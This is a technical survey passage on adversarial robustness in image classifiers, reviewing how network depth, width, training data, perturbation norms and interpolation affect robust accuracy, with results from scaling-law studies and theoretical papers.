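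Part of the difference between 2.4 and 0.5 points arises because there were more errors to remove under attack. The 152-layer network had an error rate of about 58% under attack, compared with about 21% for its ordinary counterpart on unaltered images. The extra layers therefore removed about 4% of the errors under attack and 2% of the ordinary errors. By this measure, adversarial training still benefits more from depth than ordinary training does, but less than twice as much.

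Some details of training mattered much more than depth. When Xie and Yuille stopped mixing unaltered images into the training batches, accuracy under attack rose from 20.9% to 39.2%. They attribute this to batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using averages over each batch. Altered and unaltered images produce different averages, so those from a mixed batch suit neither. In another comparison, which kept the mixed batches, training with 30 PGD steps instead of 10 added 19.7 points. Poor choices about such details could easily hide the benefit of a larger network.

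Depth and width affect robustness differently, even when they add similar amounts of computation. The first number in a WideResNet's name is its number of layers, and the second is a multiplier for their width. WideResNet-46-15 and WideResNet-28-20 take about the same time to train on CIFAR-10. At the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the deeper and narrower network is more robust by 0.96 points with the standard training images and by 0.66 points with 500,000 extra images. Repeated runs of a smaller network varied by about 0.25 points, so the advantage of depth is probably real but small. A parameter count is therefore only a rough guide to the capacity that matters for robustness.

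### Robust overfitting

A network large enough to fit the perturbed training images may still do badly on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this problem robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and found it in four image datasets. Accuracy under attack on new images fell late in training, even though the loss on perturbed training images kept falling.

| Images | Perturbation set | Best accuracy under attack | Accuracy at the end | Drop |
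|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% | 31.8 |

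Overfitting occurs under both norms. The drop is smaller under ℓ2 on the three small-image datasets but larger on ImageNet. However, the radii differ in severity, so the table can't show that either norm is more prone to overfitting.

With early stopping, which uses the network from the point in training where it performed best, ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10 had an error rate of 43.2% under attack, about the same as the 43.4% published for TRADES. The TRADES result also depended on early stopping. When Rice and colleagues reproduced it, the error rate was 44.1% at its lowest and 50.6% at the end of training. They concluded that early stopping could match the gains of almost all the newer training methods.

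That conclusion was slightly too strong. With early stopping for both methods and a stronger set of attacks, TRADES is still about one percentage point more accurate than PGD training. Rice and colleagues also used the test images to choose when to stop, which makes their best figures a little optimistic, a bias that a separate validation set avoids.

In Rice and colleagues' experiments, wider networks reached higher robustness, so the results don't support the idea that the networks overfitted because they were too large. As a network grows, its ordinary test error often falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent, and they found the same pattern in adversarial training. Changing the size did not stop robustness from declining late in training. Penalties on the weights and two ways of altering the training images did no better than early stopping alone. Only adding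 unlabelled images sometimes produced a more robust network, and this happened just at certain points in training.

### More data for larger networks

Extra images have since proved more useful than these early results suggested. With early stopping, a WideResNet-28-10 reaches 50.8% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10. Adding 500,000 photographs labelled by another network raises this to 58.4%. A later recipe with the same number of extra images reaches 62.8% with this network and 65.9% with a WideResNet-70-16, which has more than seven times as many parameters. In these comparisons, the extra data helped more than the extra parameters.

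Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 CIFAR-10 models, varying the network's size, the loss, the number of attack steps and the length of training. Some models also used a million images from a generative model. Without these images, robustness depended heavily on the choice of loss and on averaging the weights over time. Adding the images made those choices matter less and model size matter more.

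To measure the return on computation, Debenedetti and colleagues took the most robust model at each level of training computation and fitted a power law:

$$\text{accuracy}=C\times(\text{computation})^{0.01}$$

With an exponent of 0.01, accuracy rises very slowly with computation. Starting from 60%, ten times as much computation would give about 61.4%, and a hundred times as much would give about 62.8%. Reaching 70% would take roughly five million times as much. This last figure is very uncertain because the published exponent has only one significant digit. An exponent of 0.015, which would round up to 0.02, would reduce the multiple to about 29,000.

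The law also describes a particular way of using more computation. None of the models had more than a million synthetic images, so the extra computation went into larger networks, stronger attacks and more passes through the same data. Small differences in implementation also mattered. Debenedetti and colleagues reimplemented a method with a published accuracy under attack of 63.58%, but got 59.92%. That gap is larger than the gain their law predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation.

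### A scaling law with a ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues allowed the data to grow along with the network. For the fit, they trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, using nearly every image only once. They also varied the quality of the images, which they measured by the Fréchet inception distance F. This is a measure of how much a collection of generated images differs from real ones, and F = 0 means that it detects no difference. With N parameters and D training images, their main fit is

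$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

L is the TRADES loss on test images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the data grow. The third is the loss that remains however large both become, and only better images can reduce it. A separate linear fit gives accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack as about 1.26 − 0.75L.

The table shows the accuracy that these formulas predict. The best image generator in the study had F = 1.65.

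| Parameters | Training images | F | Predicted accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100 million | 1.65 | 70% |
| 1 billion | 100 million | 1.65 | 72% |
| 100 million | 1 billion | 1.65 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 1.65 | 75% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.65 | 84% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 90% |

Making the network ten times larger adds only two or three points of robust accuracy, and making the data set ten times larger adds slightly more. Predictions for a billion parameters or images are extrapolations, because the formula was fitted to smaller runs. The formula predicts about 74% for the record network of 2024, which had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million samples. That network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, which usually gives results about a point lower than this PGD attack.

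With good synthetic images, the best way to use more compute is to increase the number of parameters and the number of images at about the same rate. For 100 times as much compute, that means roughly ten times as many of each. With the worst image generator, the best split of the same compute is about 29 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as many images, because extra low-quality images add little.

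A larger network can therefore be the wrong choice for a fixed amount of computation. The previous record network had 267 million parameters and scored 70.69%. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images, and it scored 71.59%. On large, high-quality data sets, however, very small networks had higher losses than the formula predicts, so Bartoldson and colleagues left those runs out of the fit.

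### How firm is the 90% ceiling?

The ceiling of about 90% comes from the constant 0.48 in the formula, a loss well below any reached in the experiments. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a more complicated formula with a constant of 0.52, which lowers the ceiling to about 87% under the same conversion to accuracy. The data therefore suggest a limit below 100%, but its exact value depends on the formula.

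Their estimate that people would label about 90% of the attacked test images correctly supports such a limit. On the images that had fooled the network, people were on average 25 percentage points less accurate after the attack than before it, so the attack caused much of the confusion. But the close match between the human estimate and the ceiling may be partly luck, because the estimate comes from a very small study of attacks on one network and the ceiling is an extrapolation.

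If images that people misread cause the ceiling, it depends on the perturbation set as much as on the models. At an ℓ∞ radius below 8/255, an attacker could make fewer images unrecognisable, so the ceiling should be higher. A different norm would allow different changes, so the ceiling could also differ.

Getting close to the ceiling by scale alone looks impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. That is up to a billion times as many as their record network took, which was more than 10²¹. The later record of 75.28% came from adding MeanSparse to the same network without retraining it, so it doesn't test the forecast for larger networks.

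### A comparison of 36 existing models

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, September 2025) found a much larger benefit from size, but it measured a different kind of robustness. It tested 36 existing image models, each trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks had no norm limit and did not use the models' weights. They shifted colours, covered parts of the image with geometric patterns, inserted other objects, added common corruptions such as blur, or used artistic versions of the objects.

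The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change. Zimmerli and colleagues fitted its average over the six attack categories as

$$\text{success rate}=137.67-12.53\log_{10}N-0.46\log_{10}D$$

where N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training images. Ten times as many parameters lowers the success rate by 12.5 percentage points, while ten times as many images lowers it by only half a point. When they fitted data size alone, the benefit of ten times as many images appeared to be 3.2 points. Larger models in the sample tended to have more training data, so the simpler fit credited the data with part of the effect of size.

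The formula can't isolate the effect of size either, because the models also differ in architecture, training objective, image resolution and data quality. DINOv2-G, with 1.14 billion parameters, had a success rate of 10.3%, while the fit for size alone predicts about 20%. Swinv2-L, with only 198 million parameters, had a rate of 16.8%, while the same fit predicts about 30%. Larger models also did better among the four DINOv2 models, which provide a cleaner comparison because they share an architecture family and the same 142 million training images.

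None of this measures what larger models gain from adversarial training. The attacks apply preset kinds of change and do not search for the worst perturbation of each image. In a separate experiment, Zimmerli and colleagues did train three networks on images covered with geometric patterns. This made the networks more robust to new shapes and rotations of the patterns but not to new colours. All three were ResNet-50s, so the experiment can't show whether a larger network would have done better.

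### Does size help outside the training norm?

The scaling laws of Debenedetti and Bartoldson cover only ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, and the depth experiments of Xie and Yuille also used ℓ∞. These studies therefore can't show whether a larger network trained against attacks in one norm becomes more robust to attacks in another.

Croce and Hein's results on training against several norms allow a rough comparison of model sizes. When trained only against ℓ∞, their small ResNet-18 had 48.1% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack and 6.3% under ℓ1 attack, while the much larger WideResNet-70-16 had 65.6% and 8.1%. The larger network was thus 17.5 points better in the training norm but less than two points better in ℓ1. After training that alternated between ℓ1 and ℓ∞, union accuracy was 51.2% for the larger network and 42.4% for the smaller one.

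These figures suggest that larger networks mainly gain protection against the perturbations used in training, and that they can gain it in several norms if training includes them. But the networks were trained with different procedures, so size is not the only possible cause. Protection may also transfer better between norms that are less opposed than ℓ∞ and ℓ1. In the 2025 fine-tuning study, large models were ranked more consistently across types of perturbation than small models were, although a ranking doesn't show how much accuracy a model keeps. A direct test would be to train networks of several sizes on the same data, separately against each norm, and attack each network in every norm.

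## When model complexity helps robustness and when it harms it

Experiments show how much robust accuracy a larger network gains, but not how many parameters or examples a robust fit requires. Some theorems imply that a robust model must be very large, and others that extra complexity makes a model less robust. Most of these results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the data, the perturbation norm and how closely the model fits its training examples.

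### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the ℓ2 length of the input change that causes it. A perturbation of length ε can change the output by at most Lε, so a small L means a smooth function.

Suppose the labels contain random noise, and a model with P parameters fits n examples of d numbers each with a squared error clearly below the noise level. Up to logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant is then at least of the order

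$$L\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{P}}$$

With 10,000 examples of d = 100 numbers each, a model with 10,000 parameters can generally fit the data, but its Lipschitz constant L is at least about 10. Reducing L to about 1 takes about a million parameters. Fitting the data smoothly therefore takes d times as many parameters as just fitting it.

The proof first bounds the chance that a single smooth function fits random labels. In high dimensions, the function's values cluster tightly around their mean, so the chance that it matches all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with P parameters behaves like roughly exp(P) separate functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if P is at least about nd/L².

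The theorem needs three conditions:

- The labels are noisy. Without noise, a small and smooth function might fit the data perfectly.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which is the clustering property used in the proof. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere both have it.
- The parameters have limited size. Bubeck and Sellke show that the law can fail without this limit for networks with three or more layers.

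The law is close to the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always at least a distance of 1 apart, so a smooth function with n(d + 1) parameters can have a separate bump at each training example. Training a small network to imitate a large robust one doesn't avoid the law unless the large network is exponentially large.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, the law gives nd, or about 47 million parameters. But the images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, and an effective dimension of 15 to 150 lowers the estimate to about 1 to 10 million. In the experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. The experiments measured ℓ∞ robustness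 on test images, while the law concerns ℓ2 smoothness and the fit to training data.

### Where the law stands in 2026

The law was originally a conjecture about two-layer networks with weights of any size. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) reports that Shmalo proved it in July 2026, up to one logarithmic factor, for networks with piecewise-linear units such as ReLUs. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension by Das and colleagues from squared error to common classification losses.

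The factor d depends on the inputs. Peter extends the law to data with heavier tails than a Gaussian, but the full rate is guaranteed only when the number of parameters is not much larger than the number of examples. With more parameters, the bound weakens and requires only about n√d parameters for a smooth fit, instead of about nd. For MNIST's raw pixels, that is 1.7 million instead of 47 million. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) allows any bounded inputs. According to Peter, its bound for parametrised models is on the order of √(n/P), which requires only about as many parameters as examples.

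Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee that a model is robust. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, networks whose first layer is random and untrained. In their setting, these models are not robust at any size, while another type of model becomes robust once it has about nd parameters.

### How many examples robustness needs

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes of points, each drawn from a spherical Gaussian in d dimensions. The centres are θ and −θ, where θ has length √d, and the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of about d^(1/4). Each feature alone is only weakly related to the class, but one training example is enough to build a linear classifier with an error of at most 1%, because the classifier combines the evidence from all d features.

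An ℓ∞ adversary can perturb all these clues at once. For radii ε from about d^(−1/4)/4 up to 1/4, ε²√d examples, up to a constant factor, are enough to learn a classifier with a robust error of at most 1%. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every learning method has an expected robust error close to one half. At a fixed radius, the number of examples needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to √d, which is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels.

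This lower bound applies to models of any complexity. The training examples leave some uncertainty about θ, and the opponent can subtract the best estimate of θ from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Given the training data, the two classes then look identical. The same perturbation works against every learning method, so a larger network can't compensate for having too few examples.

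In a similar model with features of −1 or 1, a more complex classifier does help. Linear classifiers again need far more data to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to −1 or 1 undoes every ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1. It can learn from a single example. Schmidt and colleagues found that a rounding layer also greatly reduced the data needed on the nearly black-and-white MNIST images, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

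One CIFAR-10 network fitted the perturbed training images completely but had only 47% accuracy on test images under attack. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly.

### Matching the weight norm to the perturbation norm

For linear models, the data requirement depends on two norms: the one that limits the perturbation and the one that limits the weights. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, measure complexity by how well a family of models can fit random labels. This quantity, called Rademacher complexity, bounds the gap between training and test error. Suppose the perturbations have an ℓp norm of at most ε and the weights have an ℓr norm of at most W. The complexity under attack is then at most the ordinary complexity plus

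$$\frac{\varepsilon W}{2\sqrt n}\,\max\!\big(d^{\,1-1/p-1/r},\,1\big)$$

A lower bound of the same form confirms the dependence on dimension. The table gives the last factor for d = 3,072, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image.

| Perturbation norm | ℓ1 limit on weights | ℓ2 limit on weights | ℓ∞ limit on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 55 | 3,072 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| ℓ1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The factor comes from the dual norm. If 3,072 equal weights have an ℓ2 norm of 1, their ℓ1 norm is about 55, so an ℓ∞ perturbation can change the weighted sum 55 times as much as it could with a single weight of 1. The factor disappears when the weight norm is the dual of the perturbation norm, or an ℓr norm with a smaller r than the dual. Using the same norm for perturbations and weights can therefore be a bad match, as it is with ℓ∞.

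Because the term shrinks with √n, offsetting a factor of 55 takes 3,072 times as many examples, if W stays the same. But W usually depends on the norm as well. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, point out that the best choice therefore depends on how many features matter. Take ℓ∞ perturbations, 512 features and a correct rule whose non-zero weights are all 1:

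| Non-zero weights in the correct rule | W × factor, ℓ1 limit | W × factor, ℓ2 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 2 × 22.6 = 45 |
| 512 | 512 × 1 = 512 | 22.6 × 22.6 = 512 |

The ℓ1 limit is much better when only four features matter, but it has no advantage in this term when all features matter. If the correct rule uses every feature and each input has only a few non-zero entries, the ordinary part of the bound favours the ℓ2 limit, even under ℓ∞ attack.

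For networks with one hidden layer, the bound of Awasthi and colleagues contains the same factor for mismatched norms and also grows with the square roots of the dimension and the number of hidden units. This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that wider networks generalise worse.

### How training selects a norm

When many sets of weights fit the training data, the training algorithm favours some of them, a tendency called implicit bias. It can favour weights that are small in a particular norm even if the modeller never specifies one. Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers trained against ℓp perturbations, on data that some linear rule can classify robustly. Gradient descent approaches the direction of the robust solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, approaches the direction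 of the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm. Both results assume infinitely small steps.

The architecture can have the same effect. Suppose we write each weight of a network as w = u² − v² and train u and v by gradient descent, which favours small values of u² + v². The smallest value of u² + v² that produces a given w is |w|, so gradient descent favours a small ℓ1 norm, although the network can represent only linear rules. (The proof guarantees only a point that satisfies the conditions for an optimum, which may not be the optimum.) Such a network has twice as many parameters as an ordinary linear model, so we can't infer from a parameter count which norm training will favour.

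Tsilivis and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 512 features and ℓ∞ perturbations. When all the features mattered, the three methods generalised about equally well after ordinary training. After adversarial training with few examples, the gap between training and test accuracy was more than 20 points larger for gradient descent on the ordinary linear model than for the two methods that favour a small ℓ1 norm. The bounds don't predict such a large difference here. When only four features mattered, the two methods that favour a small ℓ1 norm generalised better even without perturbations, and their lead grew with adversarial training.

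The choice of algorithm stops mattering when the perturbation radius reaches the largest that any linear rule can withstand on the training data, because only one direction of the weights is then possible.

The results for neural networks are less clear. Tsilivis and colleagues trained small networks with one hidden layer to distinguish twos from sevens, using 250 MNIST images. They compared gradient descent with sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount. With ordinary training, the choice hardly mattered. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2, both methods reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but sign descent was 4.1 points better on test images. On convolutional networks, gradient descent did better. The differences grew with larger radii and fewer images. The theory can't yet predict which algorithm will suit a given network.

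### When extra features help in one norm and hurt in another

*Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) examines what happens as a linear model gets more features than training examples. It studies the minimum-norm solution, which fits the training data exactly with the smallest possible ℓ2 norm. An attack of size ε raises the absolute prediction error by ε times the dual norm of the coefficients.

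Suppose there are 100 examples, the features are independent with variance 1, the true coefficients have an ℓ2 norm of 1, and the noise also has variance 1. The asymptotic formula gives these values:

| Features | ℓ2 norm of the coefficients | Upper limit on their ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.22 | 17.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 14.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 14.2 |

An ℓ2 attack does about one-ninth as much damage to a model with 10,000 features as to one with 200. An ℓ∞ attack does almost as much damage to the larger model as to the smaller one, since the ℓ1 norm stays close to its upper limit in simulations. Ribeiro and Schön only conjecture this last result.

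The gain under ℓ2 attack isn't very useful here, since the model resists perturbations mainly by barely using its features. At 10,000 features, its expected squared error on unaltered data is about 2.0, the same as predicting zero for every input.

The comparison also depends on how the features scale. Dividing every feature by √d keeps the typical length of the input constant. As d increases, the ℓ2 norm of the coefficients then levels off, while the ℓ1 norm grows with √d. A fixed ℓ∞ radius also grows relative to each feature, so part of the apparent fragility comes from holding the radius constant.

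Extra features can also improve ordinary accuracy while making a model less robust. In one example, each of d features equals the target divided by √d, plus noise of variance 1/d. A rule that gives every feature a weight of 1/√d has an expected squared error of 1/d, and its ℓ1 norm is √d. Going from 100 to 10,000 features cuts the squared error from 0.01 to 0.0001 but raises the amount that an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1 can add to the absolute error from 1 to 10. An ℓ2 attack of size 0.1 can add 0.1 in both cases.

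*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) also gives an example in which extra features make a minimum-norm solution more robust. For the minimum-ℓ2 solution under ℓ∞ attack, the paper's upper bound grows with the square root of the number of features.

### The cost of fitting every example

A large model can usually fit its training data exactly, which is called interpolation. Interpolation often does little harm on unaltered data, but Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) prove in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that it can reduce robustness even when every label is correct.

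In linear regression with ℓ2 perturbations that leave the true answer unchanged, the fitted weights can be too small in the true direction, and they can include components in irrelevant directions. Both errors count equally on unaltered data, but an adversary can exploit only the irrelevant components. A ridge penalty shrinks these components faster than it harms the component in the true direction.

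With twice as many features as examples and a radius of 0.4, the formula gives the interpolating solution an error of 0.50 on unaltered data and 0.77 under attack. A ridge penalty of 0.2 raises the first error to 0.52 and lowers the second to 0.75. The gain under attack is small, but interpolation does worse as the number of features grows. With eight times as many features as examples, the interpolating solution has an error of 1.09 under attack, while predicting zero for every input gives an error of 1.

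Fitting noisy labels too closely can also harm robustness. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) prove that methods that fit the training labels exactly or almost exactly can't reach the best possible error under attack, whatever their form or number of parameters. The result holds for any ℓp norm from ℓ1 to ℓ∞. A looser fit avoids this extra error, whereas an exact fit has to pass through each noisy label, so an opponent can move a new input onto a nearby training example with a large error.

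If a model fits noisy training labels exactly, more data can make it less robust. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, and an ℓ∞ opponent can move each coordinate by 0.1. Away from the edges, the opponent can reach 4% of the square. That area contains about four of 100 training examples, and the largest label error among them is typically 1.4 standard deviations. With 10,000 examples, it contains about 400, and the largest error is typically 3.1. A method that averages nearby labels would become more accurate with the extra data.

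Large models can fail in a similar way when the uncertainty set consists of groups of examples instead of perturbations. Group distributionally robust training minimises the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_g}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Here D_g is the distribution of group g. A rare group might be waterbirds photographed on land, in a collection where most waterbirds appear on water. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) found that large networks could bring the training loss close to zero in every group. The worst-group objective then has almost no further effect on training, yet the networks still did badly on new examples from the rare groups. Combining the objective with a stronger-than-usual ℓ2 penalty or early stopping raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on two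 image tasks and one language task.

### Two favourable results for transformers

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, prove that a simplified transformer can fit perturbed training data almost perfectly and still be robust on new data. Each artificial image has one patch that identifies its class, while the other patches contain only noise. If the signal is strong enough for the number of training examples, the test error under ℓ2 attack is at most

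$$\exp\!\Big(-C\,d\,s^2\,\big(1-\tfrac{\tau}{\|\mu\|_2}\big)^2\Big)$$

where s is the ratio of signal to noise, μ is the signal, τ is the perturbation radius for each patch and C is a constant. If the bound is 0.01% without an attack, it rises to 10% when the radius is half the length of the signal.

The transformer's extra complexity helps only at small perturbation radii, where attention learns to concentrate on the informative patch. At moderate radii, the perturbations prevent this, so attention stays spread evenly over the patches and the transformer behaves like a linear model. The guarantee still holds but requires a stronger signal or more examples.

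Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, study in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. Their opponent shifts the distribution of tasks by up to a Wasserstein distance ρ. For a one-layer transformer with simplified attention, they bound the increase in risk, apart from a term of order 1/n, by

$$C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{h}}+\frac{\rho^2}{2\sqrt n}$$

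where h is the dimension of each attention head, n is the number of examples in the prompt and C₁ is a constant. They conclude that the largest safe shift grows with √h, so four times the head dimension would double it. Simulations with h from 4 to 1,024 gave a similar exponent, 0.45 instead of 0.5.

However, the second term doesn't contain h, so the bound supports this rule only while the first term is larger. With 100 examples and a tolerated increase of 0.2, the bound can't guarantee safety for shifts above 2, however large the model. Tests on 21 language models with up to 7 billion parameters gave qualitative support, but also showed that a model must be able to learn from its prompt before size can make it robust.

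### Assumptions that change the answer

Bubeck and Sellke show that a model can fit noisy labels smoothly, whereas Peng and Yang show that fitting them reduces robustness. The main difference between the two settings is how densely the examples fill the input space. In Bubeck and Sellke's construction, the examples are high-dimensional and so far apart that a small perturbation of a new input rarely reaches one. Peng and Yang keep the dimension fixed while the number of examples grows, so every neighbourhood eventually contains noisy labels.

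The papers also define robustness differently. Bubeck and Sellke bound the smoothness of a model that fits its training data, and a smooth model can still be wrong. Peng and Yang, Donhauser and colleagues, and Ribeiro and Schön measure error on new data under attack. The transformer in the vision study has an easier task than Peng and Yang's models, because its training labels contain no noise and its signal is strong relative to both the noise and the perturbation.

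Donhauser and colleagues show that correct labels don't guarantee robustness. With fewer examples than features, the data don't determine the weights in every direction, and the minimum-norm solution gives irrelevant directions some weight. How much an opponent can exploit these errors depends on the norm that limits the attack. In Ribeiro and Schön's isotropic example, adding features makes the errors much less useful for ℓ2 attacks but hardly less useful for ℓ∞ attacks.

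The law of robustness sets a minimum size only for models that fit their data below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training once the error reaches that level avoids this requirement, and they cite early-stopping experiments by Rice and colleagues as support. A smaller model can then be smooth, but Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound on the number of training examples still applies.
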